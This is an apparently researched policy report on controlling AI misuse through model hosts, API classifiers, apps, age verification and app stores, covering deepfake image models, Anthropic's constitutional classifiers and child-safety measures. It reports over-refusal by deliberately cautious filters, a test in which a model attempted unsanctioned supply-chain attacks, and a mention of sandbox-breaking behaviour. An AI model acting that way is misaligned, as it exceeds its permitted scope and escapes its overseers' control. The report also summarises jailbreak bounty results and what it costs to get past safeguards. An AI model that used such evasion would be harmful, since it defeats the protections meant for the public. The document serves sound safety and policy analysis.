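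Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. It includes AI chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what people would do if a developer withheld a particular set of weights.

### Hosting sites and altered models

After a model's weights are released, model-hosting sites are the last place where anyone can control distribution on a large scale. Hugging Face, the best known, held more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Civitai specialises in image models. Both sites host original models and altered versions, many of which are small add-on files that let an image model produce a particular style or face.

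*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 model variants for making images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. In a smaller sample the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the variants depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

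The study didn't establish that all the models in this figure make sexual images, though reports often cite it that way. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they relied on names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai variants "sexy" and far fewer "nude". Many of the others could probably produce sexual images too, since uploaders had reason to hide a purpose the site prohibited.

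Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its site but left a gap by allowing models of real people whose sample images were non-sexual. It had more success where it actively enforced a rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for producing photorealistic images of children.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face.

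Discussion of such resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) interpret this in *It Takes a Forum* as possible displacement, but the two-month delay makes the link uncertain. The ban did inconvenience at least one forum user, who could not find models of two celebrities and complained that people now had to make private replacements.

Some models moved much faster when Civitai tightened its rules on an earlier occasion, 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that a large number of them appeared on an archive site the next day. Across eight hosting sites, the paper counted 23,947 models whose makers advertised uses that at least one major site restricts, a broad definition that includes copyright infringement and some lawful pornography. Hosting sites had copied 41% of these models from one another. About 1,000 models, 12% of those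 in the archive, were still available there after Civitai had removed them.

Cui and colleagues report a much higher figure. Of the sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but remained available. Wang and colleagues counted everything relevant they could find in the archive, while Cui and colleagues counted the models abusers were sharing. People have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. Neither study shows how many models became unavailable everywhere after being removed, or how many people gave up looking.

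Users can run many of these models without downloading them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 available through two commercial APIs, whose operators could refuse to run them.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hosting sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, because removing them later achieves so little. Wang and colleagues want sites to share digital fingerprints of banned models so that other sites could ban them too. Both proposals require a site to recognise a harmful model first, and according to Mai and colleagues, no established method can detect a model built to make sexual images of a particular person. A site could generate images and compare them with a photograph of the victim, but this could create new abusive images. Researchers have found ways to flag models built for child sexual abuse material without generating anything, but these methods detect a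 type of content and cannot identify an individual victim.

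## How well do filters at the API work?

A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access through an API can change what the model may do at any time, for every user at once.

### What a host can do with a request

If a user asks a hosted model for help making a nerve agent, the host can screen the request before the model receives it, as with an image edit. It can also check a written answer as the model produces it and cut it off mid-sentence. Afterwards, the host can compare the exchange with everything else the account has sent, slow down or suspend the account, and keep a record for investigators. The developer of a downloaded model can't do any of these things.

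Ansari listed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all identify accounts, limit the rate of requests and filter outputs. But Ansari rated output filtering adequate against only two of twelve kinds of adversary, defined by combining four roles (such as user or deployer) with three levels of capability.

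Hosts can act within hours if a blunt measure, such as suspending all access, is enough, but a precise one takes longer. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for all users, then spent about two weeks reviewing the researchers' report and training a better classifier. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

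### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has described its filters in two papers. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal one works on most questions in a field, so an amateur could rely on it through all the steps of making a weapon.

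They built the filter in three stages:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers on both sides of the line. The researchers then varied these by translating, rephrasing and disguising them.
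3. They trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the request. The other follows the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate gets too high.

To cover a new danger, the company rewrites the list and retrains the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

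The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. A version that covered only chemical weapons blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

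The paid testers therefore spent their 3,000 hours attacking one system, while the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a more usable one that they never attacked. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

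### A cheap check before an expensive one

The second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), began with a weakness in the first design. Each classifier judged only part of the exchange, so the system could miss a harmful exchange in which the request and the answer each looked innocent. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

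To cut the cost, they put a much cheaper check in front of it:

1. While a model writes, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes each word. A probe takes a weighted sum of these and gives a running estimate of harm. The model has already done most of the work, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier, which is itself a small language model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
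3. The system combines the two results and refuses if the total is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The second step cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe had picked out. A false alarm from the probe doesn't affect the user, so the researchers could make it oversensitive. In tests, the probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone, because they tend to make different mistakes.

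| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

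The 3.5% is a share of the older filter's cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older filter added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the first paper, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The cascade probably accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. They also don't report how many of the refused requests were harmful, so readers can't use the base-rate formula to work out what share of the blocks were correct.

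Testers found one serious vulnerability in the last system, meaning an attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. It took 30 hours to find, and no tester found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against the version without the probe, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. One discovery is too few to show that the last system is safer than the two before it. The discovery rate also depends on how the testers spent their time, since failed attempts lower it whether they were careless or clever. It is therefore a poor guide to the chances of a skilled attacker who keeps trying.

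Evading a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other. They found the gap between the two worrying, because someone may invent a technique that lowers the score even less.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic's staff wrote both papers, so independent tests are especially important. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the strongest safeguards are getting harder to break. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, it measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

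Filters make jailbreaking harder, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could generate them against the best-defended systems.

Results also vary widely between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That cost would deter a curious teenager but is unlikely to deter a government. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area.

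AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences, and Davies found that a model's general ability predicted very little of its resistance. Companies also put more effort into defending against some dangers than others. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. None of these results shows how well API filters stop fake nudes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but left non-consensual sexual images for a later version.

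Outsiders can only test what companies let them test. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might lose access to the two companies' new models. Days later, AISI published a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. That was a sensible way to study the model, but it doesn't show how well the filters work.

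### When the filter is deliberately too cautious

With Fable 5, a particular user's experience can be far from the filter's average. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to ensure that a minor jailbreak usually unlocks only these probably harmless requests. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. Through the API, developers get a refusal unless they have turned on this fallback.

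The filters immediately interfered with independent evaluations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they diverted about 8% of the tasks in one general set of tests and 35% in another. The testing company Vals AI reported that the filters blocked nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93% when the weaker model answered the blocked questions and 56% when each block counted as a failure.

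These tests contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic does, so their results don't contradict the 0.05% figure, which also comes from an earlier filter with a narrower purpose. A filter that refuses one request in 2,000 overall can still refuse almost every request from a virologist.

A cleaner measurement came in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to a footnote in Anthropic's results cited in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026).

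Anthropic has since reduced the number of requests that are wrongly blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic described as equally strong.

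### Different rules for different people

A host can also vary safeguards according to who is asking, which is not possible with the weights alone. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as debugging. The other two groups are low-risk tasks, many of which the filters still catch because of their safety margin, and high-risk tasks that professionals perform every day. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, does much the same work as a criminal hacker and differs only in having the owner's permission. Anthropic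 blocks this work on Fable until it can limit access to "known good actors".

Biology has the same difficulty. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August, Anthropic was still sending questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to several models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

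The US government sometimes limits who can use a company's model. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that it also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When Mythos 5 came back in June, it went first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

Restrictions by country are even cruder. Ansari found that hosts can control which region serves a request, but region is a poor guide to nationality. The June order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, so it barred a French engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris. Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign nationals from Americans in real time, so it shut everyone out.

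The people most likely to lose out are those with a legitimate purpose and no institution to vouch for them, such as a freelance security researcher or a biologist at a small foreign laboratory. The suspension in June hurt established defenders too. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse it. Verification can also let in people who would do harm. It establishes who someone is, but a qualified biologist can have bad intentions, and a thief can take over a verified account.

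### How much harm passes through an API?

API filters don't apply to downloaded models. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In June, the security leaders warned that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was filling the gap Fable had left.

In response, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to allow most of the rest. It chose this approach because, when it investigated the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could identify the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak wouldn't matter today because every scanner detects the flaw.

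Filters at the API are a good way to limit outputs as long as the best hosted models can do things that downloaded ones can't, so each filter is useful only for a limited time. They offer little help with fake nudes, which people can already make with downloaded models, although a refusal may still stop casual users.

### Does the host have to read everything?

A company that hosts a model must process a request to answer it, so running a classifier gives the company no text it didn't already have. The harm to privacy comes mostly from keeping the text, linking it to a name and letting employees read it.

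Hosts keep a good deal of customer data. Ansari reports that OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can apply for exemptions, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Fable 5 because of the model's 30-day retention rule. Law firms and companies with trade secrets have similar reasons to hesitate. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

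A host could keep fewer records by checking each exchange as it happens and storing only those it flags. With a filter like Cunningham and colleagues', it would store about one exchange in 2,000. This works well for single dangerous requests but badly for a plan that someone spreads over weeks, because the host would have deleted the early, innocent-looking requests before later ones revealed their purpose. To catch such plans, the host has to store unflagged exchanges too, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

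### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic's employees write the constitution that determines which chemistry questions millions of people may ask. The company has published its categories for cybersecurity and invited comments by email, but it decides what to do with the comments. Sharma and colleagues also left some details of their system out of their paper for security reasons, so outsiders can't check all of it.

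Government involvement doesn't necessarily give users more say. Anthropic developed its new Fable classifier with the US government, and says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, complained that users have "no say whatsoever" in how much caution is enough, and that Anthropic apparently had none either.

Customers who dislike one company's filter can choose another company. That is a reasonable safeguard against a prudish or politically biased filter, but it is dangerous where weapons are concerned, because attackers can switch too, and FAR.AI's prices show how much they would save. Anthropic itself wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. A common minimum would be easiest to justify for the harms that almost everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis began its index with those.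 It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. A single rule for every company on those subjects would also leave users with no alternative.

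## What can an app control that the model provider cannot?

A provider's filter serves many apps, and an answer that is right in one can be wrong in another. Suppose somebody asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous and how soon the damage appears. In a hospital app that only staff can log in to, the question probably comes from a doctor treating an overdose, who needs a direct answer. In a children's homework app, it may come from a child who is thinking about suicide. That child needs help from a person, and telling them the dose could do harm.

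### The argument from context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. They base this on cases where the model lacks the information to decide, such as phishing, in which an email tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

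Safety engineers in other fields already assess systems for particular uses. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out. Research on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically looks at dangers that don't depend on a particular use.

The hospital wants its staff to get the right answer to the painkiller question, so it will tell the model that it is serving clinicians, and the model can act on that. A phisher, by contrast, hides the purpose of the email, and can hide it from an email-writing app as easily as from the model. The argument for control by the app therefore holds only when the developer is honest and knows something useful about the user. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

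Context matters very little for AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is unacceptable everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an exception and want models to refuse to make it. They also listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture has consented. An app usually can't either. Narayanan and Kapoor still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, because it burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails would.

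Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes care. Narayanan and Kapoor concede some exceptions, so the dispute is largely about how many there are. In biology, a hard case, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic's later filters let most ordinary users through but blocked nearly all of one testing company's biology questions, which is close to what the argument implies.

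### The tools an app has

The easiest tool to use is a set of standing instructions, text that the developer sends to the model with every conversation. The hospital could use them to tell the model that all users are clinicians, and the homework app could tell it that users are children. The model may not always follow such instructions, so developers also restrict what the app does. A homework app can decline everything except schoolwork with little loss to its users. It can also leave out features that are likely to cause problems, such as image uploads. Because users have accounts, the app can check their ages, give parents some control and ask a person to review worrying conversations.

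Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, what controls they used between July and September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI gave under-18s a separate model with stricter filters and fewer characters, and notified them after an hour's use. Chai switched to a different model when a user's message looked inappropriate. Nomi stopped users from sharing the companions they created. eSafety published the companies' answers without testing whether the controls worked.

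Character.AI had only 16 human moderators, 11 of them contractors. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, it had roughly 20 million monthly users at about that time, which is about one moderator for every 1.25 million users.

### Why Character.AI stopped filtering and excluded minors

Character.AI's teen filters let through a lot of harmful content. Testers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, used accounts registered to children and logged 58 instances of harm to mental health. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents. The count covers only what testers found, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary child would encounter such harm.

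On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It limited those chats to two hours a day at first and set 25 November as the date for ending them. Under-18s could still use its games and storytelling features. Matt Navarra, a social media analyst quoted in the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, saw the decision as an admission that filtered chats were not enough.

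Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, explain that protecting minors normally requires classifying users by age and content by suitability. A company that removes minors from chat altogether no longer has to decide which of their conversations are harmful, but protection then depends entirely on identifying which users are minors.

It is doubtful that Character.AI can do that. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes its age restrictions as weakly enforced and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a January 2026 complaint that the company lacked effective age verification. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in November that some adults were also being warned that they would lose access to chat, though the company had not yet given them a way to prove their age.

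The exclusion also took away harmless conversations. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, some users described losing something that had helped them cope. One recommended blocking sexual material and setting sensible limits for younger users, without removing the rest. But another user described telling a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language. Failures like this show why a company might doubt that it could enforce such limits.

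Character.AI is also a small part of children's use of AI. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used it, while 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Limits on general-purpose assistants would reach far more children.

### How accurately can an app tell a user's age?

An app can check a user's age by asking for a document, estimating it from a face, inferring it from behaviour or relying on a parent. It may already have other evidence of the user's age. Georgetown Law (2025) examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and identified several ways a platform can learn that a user is a minor, including the age given at sign-up and data in its advertising systems.

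OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, its software considers the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the software estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a restricted version, now called ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

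ChatGPT's age-detection system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised in March 2026. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode but gives no rate.

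The base rate is much more favorable for this system than for a filter that looks for rare abuse, because roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users are minors. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of adults (an invented figure), it would restrict about 9 million adults and 88 million minors, so about 91% of its restrictions would be correct.

If the system moves an adult into teen mode, they can get out by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only the date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI has called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Adults who send neither can keep using ChatGPT in teen mode.

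Facial age estimation has better figures because NIST, the US standards agency, tests commercial products. The first results, in May 2024, showed average errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years in tests aimed at protecting children online, according to Biometric Update. To allow for such errors, an app with a limit of 18 can admit people who appear to be at least 25 and send everyone else to a second check, such as a document check. Regula, which sells identity checks, describes this as a common setting.

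In one set of photographs from the 2024 test, between 4.7% and 35.3% of minors passed as 25 or older, depending on the product. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the best product had reduced this to 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

The seven-year buffer shifts much of the burden to young adults. Even a product that estimated every age perfectly would send all 18- to 24-year-olds to the second check, and those without documents might never pass it.

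### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some settings and receive alerts when the teenager seems to be in serious danger, but they can't read the conversations.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts just before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards, using more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, although the chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay.

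The testers also tried to trigger the age prediction. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode. The model had the information, but the software that sets an account's age category did not act on it. That system relies partly on patterns of use and may need more than a week, which is a long time for a 13-year-old to be using the adult version.

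Parental alerts did badly too. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in conversations lasting up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The only four alerts came from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who has set up alerts may assume that silence means all is well, so a missed alert can be worse than having no alert system.

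According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Fowler acknowledges that activation can take several hours but says alerts also failed well after that. The delay would not explain why age prediction failed on adult accounts. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which makes bias against the company less likely, though the group also campaigns for stricter protection of children.

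Some of ChatGPT's answers to teenagers in crisis got worse after teen mode launched. Where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was needed, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of responses, down from 33%. It recommended a specific kind of medical or mental health professional in 58% of responses, down from 68%, but more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. A before-and-after test can't separate the effect of teen mode from other changes OpenAI may have made to ChatGPT that summer.

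Common Sense Media also found unacceptable risks in the Kids Mode of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans and favors better parental controls. Parental controls avoid collecting every adult's identity documents, but parents have to know which apps their children use. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. The two groups mentioned general assistants about equally often, but parents mentioned companion apps roughly half as often as teenagers did. People who post on Reddit aren't typical families, and a parent may know about an app without mentioning it, so this only weakly suggests that parents overlook companion apps.

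### Apps that won't or can't restrain themselves

The owner of a nudify app has no reason to restrain it, and even the owner of a lawful app may earn more by enforcing limits loosely. Chub AI, one of the companion apps eSafety questioned, blocked adult characters in Australia but showed some users a message suggesting how to get around the block.

Small developers may also lack safety staff. None of Nomi's seven employees worked solely on safety, and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. Nomi did not check the outputs of half its models for newly made child sexual abuse material. Chub AI did not check any outputs and relied on models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. None of the four apps had robust age checks during the period eSafety examined.

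Some companies responded to outside pressure. eSafety reports that after it sent its questions, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia, Nomi promised to improve its age checks, and Chai began charging Australians to chat. A subscription may keep out some children, but it doesn't verify users' ages.

### Binding apps by contract

A company that sells access to a model can require good behaviour from developers and cut off those who break its terms. For a small app that depends on one model, this threat may be more immediate than a lawsuit.

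The provider can check some of an app developer's promises more easily than others. The app sends its standing instructions to the model with each request, so the provider could easily spot an app that tells the model to undress people in photographs. Age checks and parental controls run inside the app, so the provider would have to inspect the app or demand an audit to learn whether they work.

Contracts can also leave gaps between companies. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and handled the safety mechanisms. The partner checked what users typed but not what the model wrote back.

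Little public evidence shows how strictly providers enforce their terms. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how well the developers detected misuse. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Useful reports would need to cover how many apps a provider inspected as well as how many it suspended, because few suspensions could mean either that few apps broke the terms or that the provider missed those that did.

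A model provider's contract can't restrict an app that doesn't need the provider. Chub AI used only models that members of open platforms had modified and shared, and it had further modified more than half of them itself. An app that runs such models on its own servers has no API account for a provider to cancel. When eSafety asked Chub AI how it protected children, the company withdrew from Australia.

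## Do app stores keep harmful AI apps out?

An app that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on an AI company, but it still needs customers, and many people look for apps only in Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store. Apple and Google both ban nudify apps, and they can enforce the ban in other ways besides refusing to list an app.

### What a store can do

Apple and Google review apps before listing them. The age rating depends on the developer's description of the app's content, and parental controls rely on that rating. The store then ranks the app in search results, sells the developer advertising space and handles customers' payments, keeping up to 30%. If the store finds a violation, it can remove the app or close the developer's account, and a developer whose account is closed can't publish anything in that store.

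App store reviewers never see the pictures people make with an app, so they have to judge the app as a whole. They can try it before approving it, but they learn only how it behaves at that time.

Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, summarises a Wired investigation of a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps posed as language tutors, fitness coaches and pet photo editors, but some users found a deepfake generator inside. Apple replied that the apps followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the approved content with pornography. It removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The total of 400 includes websites, so it doesn't show how many apps passed Apple's or Google's review.

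### Three audits in one year

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, audited both stores three times in 2026. Its testers gave each app an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and asked it to undress her or put her face on a naked body. The project published the results in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

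| Audit | How the testers chose apps | Apps they counted as nudify apps | Apps the stores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches for explicit terms, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | Apple 28, Google 31 |
| April | Top 10 results for 7 search terms | 18 of 46 on Apple, 20 of 49 on Google | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms, using a 13-year-old's accounts | 135 across both stores | Apple 25, Google 6 |

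The October removals come from 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Guardian's coverage, and cover only the period of the study.

The method changed each time, so the table doesn't show whether the problem grew. The January figures count 38 apps twice because they were in both stores, which leaves 64 different apps. The counts also include apps that would only put the woman in a bikini or lingerie, as EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes for October. In the first two audits, the testers used only free features. They couldn't try some apps but counted them anyway because the home screens advertised templates for undressing people.

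Some developers objected to this definition. The maker of one companion app told the Tech Transparency Project that swimwear was not sexual content "under any standard definition". A lawyer for a popular face-swap app said Google had investigated it after the January report and found no violation. A woman whose classmate makes an image of her in a bikini without her consent may well disagree with both. Still, the number of apps that produce actual nudes must be smaller than the headline counts.

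The April findings on search and advertising are harder to excuse, because a store chooses which advertisements to sell and which searches to suggest, even if it may not know what a hidden feature does. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an app that could undress people. In two searches, Google showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more such apps.

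By October, both stores had blocked searches for four of the project's 14 terms, and Apple had blocked a fifth. The other terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which a store couldn't block without hiding many ordinary apps.

Apple says it has also rejected many nudify apps on its own initiative. It hasn't published a count to compare with the audits, so outsiders can't work out what share of these apps its reviewers catch. The audits show that both stores removed dozens of apps only after someone sent them a list.

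Removal also had a limited effect, because apps that the stores deleted during the October audit kept working on the test phones. Delisting an app stops new downloads, but people who already have it, including anyone who installed it to make fake nudes, can keep using it.

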